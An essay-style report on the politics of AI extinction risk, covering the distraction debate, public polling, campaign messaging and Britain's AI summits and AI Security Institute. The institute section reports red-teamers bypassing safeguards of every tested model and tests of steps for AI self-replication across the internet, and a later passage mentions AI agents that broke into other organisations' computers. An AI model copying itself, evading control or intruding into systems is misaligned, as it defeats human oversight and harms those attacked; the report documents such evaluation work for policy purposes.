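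Several of the leading critics also gained Twitter followers faster while extinction was in the news. This shows that the critics still got attention, but it is weaker evidence that their causes did. A reporter who calls Gebru for a reply to Hinton will quote her on extinction, and may not have room for what she would rather discuss, such as the low pay of people who label training data.

Whether politicians paid more attention to extinction or to present harms varied with the occasion. At the Senate hearing of May 2023, present harms drew attention away from extinction, as when Blumenthal took Altman's sentence about human survival to be about jobs. The critics have a stronger case that extinction drew attention away from present harms at Bletchley Park, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said in advance that other international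 and national processes were better suited to addressing bias and false information. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes get the same attention from ministers and the press, but they rarely do.

Some politicians adopted the distraction argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee did not rule out catastrophe, but it found fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Both camps tend to miss the article's other point, that a list of "immediate harms" drawn up in London may not suit Kenya, where organised disinformation was a problem before large language models existed. In the news study, African outlets gave existential risk less coverage, and societal risks more, than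 outlets in any other region.

### Grants, budgets and bills

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her own organisation's funding from the Ford Foundation grew that year. The foundation had given it $570,000 over five years in 2021, and in August 2023 gave it $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Gebru's institute also got a larger annual sum from Ford in August 2023 than in 2021. In her London speech, Harris announced that ten philanthropies had made an initial commitment of $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

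These figures rule out little more than a sudden collapse in funding. They cover a few American donors, and some of the money may reflect priorities from before the pause letter, because foundations can take many months to decide on a grant. The figures also don't show what the same donors would have given if extinction had never come up.

The critics' best example is probably Britain's £100 million publicly funded taskforce. It was meant to work on better public services as well as safety, but by October, Computer Weekly reported, it was focusing particularly on systems that threaten public safety and global security. However, there is no sign that the Treasury would otherwise have spent the money on workers fired by an algorithm. The AI Safety Institute that Sunak announced in October was to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

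Two American examples count against the claim that talk of extinction leads politicians to act on distant dangers and neglect present ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, as well as setting reporting rules for the most powerful models. In California, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the reverse of what the claim implies.

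Newsom said the vetoed bill could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation. Rules on present harms face the same objection. In 2026 the European Union postponed duties aimed at such harms as part of a package meant to simplify the rules for business. In both cases, concern for industry was a more obvious obstacle to regulation than any competing fear about AI.

### Where the worries add up, and where they compete

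Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, once made the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He considers separately whether talk of extinction distracts individuals and whether it distracts the coalitions that lobby for laws, and thinks the evidence supports neither claim. He thinks campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

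Some measures could address both present harms and the risk of extinction. An auditor with the right to inspect a model can test it for racial bias and for help with pathogens. A regulator that has spent five years learning to inspect hiring software will at least have inspectors when more dangerous systems appear. Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to be accountable for what their systems produce, and the signatories of the pause letter wanted liability for harm. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, which *TIME* published in August 2023, that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The signatories of the letter to Sunak had a similar idea.

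The two worries compete for anything in fixed supply, such as the hours of a hearing or the staff of a small regulator. They can also compete over what a law should require. Swoboda and colleagues concede that cleaning bias and abuse out of training data would help with present harms but might be useless against extinction. A law that applies only to the largest models would not cover the risk-scoring tool that American judges were using in 2016, because such software needs little computing power. Publishing a model openly lets outsiders check it for bias and lets small companies compete, but nobody can take the model back if it turns out to help people make weapons.

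Some people who worry about extinction have the opposite complaint. They say the Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress turned against the phrase "AI safety" because it came to include bias and misinformation. They add that officials will often listen to the argument about losing control once someone explains it separately. If so, Harris's "full spectrum" made it harder to warn Washington about extinction. There is even less systematic evidence for this complaint than for the distraction claim.

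Much of the disagreement is about how large the risk of extinction is. Legislators who put it near zero will regard a hearing on it as wasted time, no matter how many hearings they also hold on bias. Few people would call a 5% chance of human extinction a distraction, and legislators who think the risk is that high will want the hearing even if one on bias has to wait.

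## Where the public ranks AI among threats

Legislators also have to consider what voters think. Since 2023 pollsters have often asked people whether AI might end humanity, and the share who express some fear of it ranges from 4% to 73%. Differences in the wording of the question explain much more of that range than changes in opinion over those years.

### Fifth of nine

In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were about each of nine things that might end the human race. Nuclear weapons and world war tied for first, with 66% at least somewhat concerned about each. Next came a pandemic (53%), climate change (52%) and AI (46%), followed by an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a worldwide inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%).

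YouGov had found the same 46% earlier that month in a much larger poll of 20,810 people. But those people had just read a question that quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have frightened them. In the second poll, YouGov asked about the pause later, listed AI among other dangers, and offered the answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% chose. The result hardly changed, so the earlier question had not created the concern.

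When YouGov asked how likely each cause was to wipe out humanity, AI dropped from fifth to seventh, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely. An act of God rose from sixth to third. People's concern about a cause evidently did not depend only on how likely they thought it was.

YouGov's respondents were also inconsistent. When YouGov asked about human extinction before naming any cause, only 43% were at least somewhat concerned. A few questions later, 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. AI researchers were similarly inconsistent in the AI Impacts survey. The order of the threats is therefore probably more reliable than the percentages.

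Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain part of this difference, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Concern about nuclear weapons varied little with age or AI use.

### From 46% to 4%

YouGov has also asked people to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 1,128 Americans in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid. Robots or AI came fifth at 16%, one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which a similar share of Britons, 17%, chose AI, the same share as chose the bees dying out. In the Western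 countries compared in YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, between 9% and 16% chose AI.

Elsey and Moss, of the non-profit research group Rethink Priorities, wanted to know which threats people would name without a list to choose from. In the summer of 2024 they asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Only 9% mentioned AI. The year before, Rethink Priorities (2023) had asked 2,444 Americans to choose the single most likely cause from a list. Only 4% chose AI, fewer than chose any of the other four specific threats listed.

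| What people had to do | Where and when | AI | Nuclear war or weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how concerned they were about each threat | US, April 2023 | 46% | 66% |
| Choose up to three causes from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% | 55% |
| Choose up to three causes from a list | US, August 2025 | 16% | 55% |
| Write down three causes | Britain, summer 2024 | 9% | 42% |
| Choose the single most likely cause | US, April 2023 | 4% | 42% |

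Someone who fears nuclear war most, then climate change, then a pandemic, then AI will be counted as concerned about AI if a pollster asks about each threat separately. With the same opinion, she will not be counted under any of the other question formats. The first format measures how many people fear a threat at all, and the others measure how many rank it near the top. Between the first row and the last, the share of people naming nuclear war falls by about a third and the share naming AI falls by more than nine-tenths, because very few of the many people who fear AI fear it most.

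The samples also differ. YouGov uses its own panel of volunteers, while Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in studies. Both weighted the answers to match the population. The 46% and the 4% both come from Americans in April 2023, so neither the country nor the date can explain the gap.

The drop from 17% to 9% in Britain gives some indication of how readily people think of AI. The real gap is probably wider, because nearly everyone in the 2024 survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. The idea may not occur to people until someone mentions it, and then seem plausible. Or it may occur to them but sound too silly to write down. The laughter in the White House briefing room makes the second explanation easier to believe.

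"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might use it to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. So it asked respondents how much they worried in daily life about any negative effects of AI, and 72% said only a little or not at all. Only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, but 22% thought so for the next 50 years, so many of the people who took the danger seriously still saw it as distant.

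Even so, Elsey and Moss cite another Rethink Priorities survey in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, higher than the medians in the AI Impacts surveys of researchers. The most common answer was about 1%, however, so a large group thought extinction very unlikely.

### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026, while Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings were in the news, Amodei called for slower AI development. Several pollsters began surveys within three weeks.

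The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Headlines gave the combined figure of 63%. "Moderate", the most common of the three answers, was not defined by a number, so people who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 40% could both choose it.

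Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The 27-point difference from YouGov's 46% in 2023 does not measure a rise in concern, because Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival and YouGov asked about the end of the human race. Someone can be concerned about a possible threat without expecting it to kill everyone.

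YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison, because the company asked about the same fear in 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Some other measures barely moved. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 69% had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, a difference that could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its result in March. A month of warnings about extinction apparently did little to change people's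 general opinion of AI, perhaps because it was already poor.

### Left, right and the choice of question

YouGov's polls differ on whether Democrats or Republicans worry more about AI. Its September results suggest that fear of extinction is more common among liberals, and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports from the same month that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. But when YouGov asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three causes of extinction, Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats did.

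| Chosen as a likely cause of extinction | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% | 56% | 12% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| An asteroid | 22% | 19% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% | 18% |

The parties' different levels of concern about climate change, shown in the second row, probably explain most of the gap. More than half of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, and few Republicans did, so Republicans had more choices left for other threats. Elsey and Moss suggested the same reason for a puzzling result in Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK seemed the most likely to mention AI and among the least likely to mention the climate. The six-point gap between the American parties could also be due to chance, since the poll included only 286 Republicans.

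A Fox News poll conducted around 1 March 2026, *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, is harder to explain away because it asked about AI on its own. It found that 52% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, as were 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters. A machine that takes control may worry conservatives more than one that kills everyone, perhaps because it sounds like a loss of freedom. The date could matter too, since by September Trump had rejected new limits on AI and some of his supporters may have followed him.

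The September polls show only a modest partisan divide over AI. *Politico* grouped people by their 2024 vote, and 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who answered "significant" or "moderate" brings the totals to 72% on the left and 61% on the right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from mid-September, reports that opinions about AI did not closely follow party or age. A Republican politician who warns that AI could destroy humanity will therefore find many Republican voters who agree, though a smaller share than a Democrat would find among Democrats.

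### People using AI, and the people who run it

Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News found that most Americans worried about both, but that more of them worried about misuse. The public therefore puts more weight on the risk Harris described in London than on the one Bostrom wrote about. This is understandable, since people misusing tools is a more familiar sight than tools acting on their own. Still, 33% is a large share for an idea that hardly anyone outside the field had heard of in 2014.

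Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In a Quinnipiac poll, 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none at all. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

This low level of trust casts some doubt on the idea that a warning is more believable when it comes from the people who make the product. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), from a consultancy that tests messages on voters, describes a first round in which people read that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This split may help explain why YouGov found a rise in concern only among liberals, since much of the alarm that September came from people inside the companies.

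People who distrust the companies may still believe their warning about the danger and conclude that someone else should be in charge, and many evidently do. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% thought it important for the United States to set up guardrails.

Support for stopping is much lower, and there is little sign that it has grown. In April 2023 YouGov asked some people about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, without mentioning the pause letter, and found 57% in favour and 22% against. Rethink Priorities, which mentioned technology leaders on both sides, found 51% in favour and 25% against. In September 2026 *Politico* found 48% in favour of pausing development and 31% against. Different wording may account for part of the decline, but a large rise in support should still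 have been visible. People tend to prefer slowing down when they are offered that choice. Quinnipiac found 47% for slowing down and 30% for stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. According to CBS News, most Americans also think their country must develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down.

### What voters put first

Many voters can fear a threat without making it a political priority. *The Argument*'s *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 American voters, conducted for the political magazine from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

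Since 25% of all voters expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two, only about 2% both expected it and ranked AI that high. This means that roughly 7% of voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These figures are rough because the magazine rounded its percentages, but they suggest that voters who think AI will probably end humanity are hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a top issue.

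But it is too harsh to say that voters "don't care." A voter who can pick only two issues may care a great deal about AI and still choose prices and healthcare, where she knows what she wants her representative to do. She may think extinction is likely but a century away, or doubt that Congress could prevent it. In Wlezien's terms, this is a wide gap with a small weight.

Answers about salience depend on the question's format, just as answers about extinction do. Pew's figure of 44% for AI came from asking about each issue separately. With two choices, the figure was 6%. It is harder still for an issue to register on the open question in Gallup (2026), and AI was missing from the September results, in which 31% named an economic problem. Those interviews began on September 1, before most of the warnings, so a later survey may show some effect. If its respondents resemble the voters in *The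 Argument*'s survey, the effect will be small.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters as long as they don't see it in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls showed that Americans did not want to end the constitutional right to abortion, but not how badly Republicans would suffer after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI, too, will become a leading issue only through a crisis, which Birkland would call a focusing event. Extinction would come too late to change voters' priorities, so the crisis would have to be a smaller disaster.

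### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Some campaigners would rather not wait for a crisis. In a paper the Centre for Future Generations published with two campaign organisations, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people who want rules for advanced AI should talk about harms close to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They think the larger risks are harder to campaign on because people are reluctant to think about death and tend to extrapolate in straight lines, which makes them underestimate anything that grows exponentially. They expect talk of closer harms to lead voters to treat AI as an important issue, and politicians to respond with structural measures that also reduce the larger risks.

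Trippenbach and his colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The survey is good evidence of which messages people prefer to hear but weaker evidence of what would mobilise them, because people who favour a message in a survey may not join a campaign.

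*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online essay that makes a similar case, compares turnout at a protest with signatures on a petition. In February 2026, about 300 people attended a protest in London, the largest that PauseAI, a group campaigning on extinction risk, had ever held. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is a little unfair because signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The petitioners also wanted a decision about one building, while the marchers wanted companies and governments around the world to change course. People may have signed the petition because the harm was nearby, or because they thought they could win.

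Other evidence from 2026 suggests that nearby harms worry more people. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but only 41% feared that a technology would end the human race. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes an Associated Press poll in which about 60% of voters, regardless of party, supported limits on new data centres. Some communities put the question on the ballot for November 2026. About two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways.

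*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also claims that talk of extinction is losing ground. It cites the Seismic Foundation, one of the organisations behind the paper, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reported that public concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Such a fast drop would be remarkable, and the American polls show nothing like it. In YouGov's polls, conservatives were as concerned in 2026 as in 2023, and liberals were much more concerned. Soares's talk at Harvard also left newcomers more worried.

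Part of the trouble may be how campaigners tell the story. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which vivid short stories about a particular person raised concern more than less vivid ones. Researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT, then edited them to match in length and tone. A story about a lost job usually includes such a person, unlike most warnings that everyone will die. But campaigners could also write vivid stories about loss of control, so part of the advantage that Trippenbach and his colleagues found could come from the storytelling rather than the subject. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also give campaigners little reason to fear that one message will weaken the other.

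The 2026 figures support the first half of the argument better than the second. Extinction messages have made more people worried, at least among American liberals, without making AI a leading issue for them. It is less clear whether messages about nearby harms can do better, and whether the resulting laws would reduce the larger risk. Engagious found that voters backed all six of the policies it tested, including a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they feared catastrophe. That suggests a politician could win support for some relevant rules without mentioning extinction. But voters angry about a data centre may be satisfied if the developer builds it in another county, even though it could train the same model there.

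## The AI summits and the British safety institute

In a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on 26 October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed the risk of human extinction from AI. He was well ahead of public opinion, since few British voters thought of AI when asked what might end humanity. The speech came a week before the summit he had announced in June. The government published its analysis of the risks on the day of the speech, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies.

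In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) began with dangers that security officials already dealt with, such as chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks and fraud. He then turned to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which people lose control of AI completely, and read out the extinction statement. He immediately added that nobody needed to be "losing sleep over" this right now, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

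Sunak described the danger as both distant and unlikely, but still concluded that leaders had to act. He said that the consequences would be extremely serious and that many of the warnings came from the companies building the technology. Journalists could emphasise either part of this message. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought "Dr Doom" was a fitting nickname, while Computer Weekly reported that the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over.

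Sunak's answer to the danger was "not to rush to regulate". He wanted to encourage innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. But he said that companies should not mark their own homework and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The state would therefore learn to test AI before regulating it. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce for this, and now announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. In the same speech he promised another £100 million for AI in medicine and almost £1 billion for a supercomputer.

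### Encouragement at Bletchley Park

The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration (UK government, 2023). Sunak had defended his invitation to China by saying that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

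*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* discusses AI's opportunities before its risks. Chambers (2023) quoted its strongest phrase, about the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration says this harm could be deliberate or unintentional, which covers both misuse and loss of control. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

The declaration was not binding. Its signatories agreed that companies building frontier models had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but they only encouraged those companies to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They set no threshold at which a company had to stop, and they appointed no inspectors. This must have made it easier for the United States and China to sign the same text. The signatories also agreed to keep meeting, first in South Korea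 and then in France.

On the second day a smaller group agreed on something more practical, that governments and developers should work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies in the group, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. China is not on the list. This agreement was also voluntary, and the British institute's access to models has depended on it ever since.

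Sunak also wanted an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The governments settled for a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. This became the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is at the British institute. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, a full one in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. About a hundred experts contribute to the report, which summarises evidence without recommending policies.

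In the 2025 edition, Bengio's contributors recorded a disagreement about whether AI systems would escape human control. They broadly agreed that the systems of the time were not capable enough to do so. Some thought later systems probably would, some thought this implausible, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Ministers could see from this that credible experts took the warning seriously, but the report did not settle whether the warning was right.

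### An inspector who needs an invitation

Sunak gave Britain the skilled people, computers and access to models needed to test AI, but not the law needed to make developers submit their models and act on the results.

The institute's staff try to get a model to do dangerous things, such as helping a beginner make a virus or breaking into a computer network, and look for ways around its safeguards. They can tell a company what they find, but they cannot delay a release. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, by contrast, have authority backed by treaties. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reported in 2024 that the institute stressed it would not "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'" or take responsibility for release decisions.

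The weakness showed within months. In 2024, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a House of Commons committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. The MPs wanted the next government to name those developers. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised this in the Commons with Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safe. Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that by mid-October the institute was again receiving American models before release. Throughout, Britain could only try to persuade companies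 to give it access.

The institute's measurements are the best case for building capacity first. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered two years of tests. The first two rows below come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and the third comes from Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

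| Test | Success in 2023 | Success in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% | Over 40% |
| Steps an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet | Under 5% | Over 60% |

Sam Altman had suggested the third kind of test to the Senate in 2023. The tests took place in controlled environments, and the institute thought current models were unlikely to succeed outside them, partly because the models struggled to obtain new computers and keep control of them. It had not seen any model try to copy itself unprompted.

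Transformer reports that people without specialist training who had an AI model were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory procedure for recreating a virus as those who had only the internet. Safeguards had improved from one generation of models to the next. Testers needed several hours, up from minutes, to find a general way around a model's safety rules, though they found one for every system they tested.

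The institute now had the kind of numbers that Ryan Hagemann had found lacking in 2016, at least for some of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control. But it made no policy recommendations, and ministers had not decided what level of self-copying would be too high, or what a developer would have to do if its model reached that level.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Over the next three summits, the hosts moved the subject away from catastrophe.

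| Summit | Title | Main text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | The potential for catastrophic harm from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Ten countries and the EU, including the United States and Britain but not China |
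| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Inclusive and sustainable AI "for people and the planet" | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Access to AI, economic growth and trustworthy systems | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

The summits' focus on safety declined less steadily than their titles suggest. The Seoul summit dropped "safety" from its name, but companies made their most specific safety promises there. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own level.

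Support for a broader agenda had also been growing in Britain. Early in 2024, a House of Lords committee complained that the government had become too narrowly focused on safety and was neglecting opportunities, as UKAuthority's *Lords urge government to be less cautious about AI* reported. It feared a few companies would take control of the market.

In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote France as a place to build AI, and announced €109 billion of investment. JD Vance, the American vice president, said on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also criticised European rules on online platforms and privacy.

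Vance's argument was about who gains from rules, and he did not try to show that people could keep control of advanced AI. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun had raised the same suspicion in 2023. The Paris statement, however, contained hardly anything that a company would have to obey.

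The United States and Britain both refused to sign it, for different reasons. Vance rejected heavy international regulation. A spokesman for Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, said the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that Starmer wanted to please President Trump, who had just returned to office, but Downing Street denied it. Britain's stated objection fit its record, since the Paris text had much less about dangerous capabilities than the one agreed at Bletchley. But governments often sign statements they find too weak, so the critics could still have been right. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also thought the summit had given too little attention to the risks, and called it a missed opportunity.

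The New Delhi summit was the first held in a developing country. Its hosts were mainly interested in who would be able to use AI, and for what. A government with no frontier AI companies to regulate has good reason to care more about access. The United States signed the declaration this time, although its delegation rejected any global governance of AI. Governments could agree again, but mostly on subjects other than the frontier AI risks that had brought them to Bletchley.

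### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. In a review of 2025, the institute described "a clearer, more focused remit".

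Some critics saw the change as another concession to Washington, where Republicans associated "AI safety" with censorship. Others, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies AI and society, objected that bias had been dropped. Their objection was fair, because bias was part of the remit Sunak had announced. For people who say that catastrophic risk crowds out present harms, the renaming is a better example than most of those they used in 2023.

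Britain continued to work on loss of control after the institute changed its name. The institute measured self-copying, and in February 2026 it reported £27 million in total funding for the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The word "security" also had a practical advantage, because ministers already had agencies, budgets and legal powers for dealing with terrorists and hackers and could treat a weapon made with AI as a new version of a familiar problem.

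The AI Security Institute belongs to an international network of similar bodies that also dropped the word "safety" from its name. Formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American member, which has also changed its name, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

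### The bill that never came

Sunak had argued that Britain should understand AI before it legislated, but Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election called for "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, included a promise to seek "appropriate legislation" for those companies.

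Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) reports that people expected a draft bill at the end of 2024 and then a consultation in autumn 2025, but neither appeared. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no dedicated AI bill either, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). It included a plan for "sandboxes", in which businesses can try out new products, including AI, under controlled conditions. In the LabourList article, a supporter of a ban on superintelligence blamed the delay on competing priorities.

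Pressure for legislation returned in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers and Anthropic employees had warned of extinction. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, MPs and peers called for an AI bill and a single regulator. They noted that the AI Security Institute had no statutory power and that developers dealt with it voluntarily. They said existing law mostly applied once someone used a system, so responsibility fell more on users than on designers. They wanted stricter duties for riskier systems. Much of their concern was for people who do not know that AI helped make a decision about them, or who cannot challenge it.

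The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further on frontier models. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the MPs heard developers promise not to release unsafe models, but found that each company applied its own thresholds and judged whether it had met them. This is roughly the system the companies had agreed to in Seoul. The committee wanted legal safeguards that applied during development, and a regulator that could pause risky training and block a release. The regulator would be separate from the institute, which would supply technical evidence.

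Companies may be more open with the institute's researchers if a separate body does the regulating, because the researchers cannot punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress while taking a careful approach to regulation. Making it the regulator could damage its relationship with the companies. But a separate regulator would also need people who understand the models, and the institute already has trouble competing with AI companies for them.

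Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, also introduced a private member's bill (one from an MP outside the government) to ban superintelligence outright. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition in the bill, which was drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It covers AI that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities. Defining superintelligence by its effects avoids specifying how intelligent a machine must be, but officials must still work out in advance which systems could have those effects. The bill would therefore also let them monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources needed to build such a system. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as unlikely to progress far without government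 support.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), he reasoned that Britain lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Even if he is right about copyright, these obstacles protect people in Britain only from a system trained there, and the AI models that worried his colleagues came from California.

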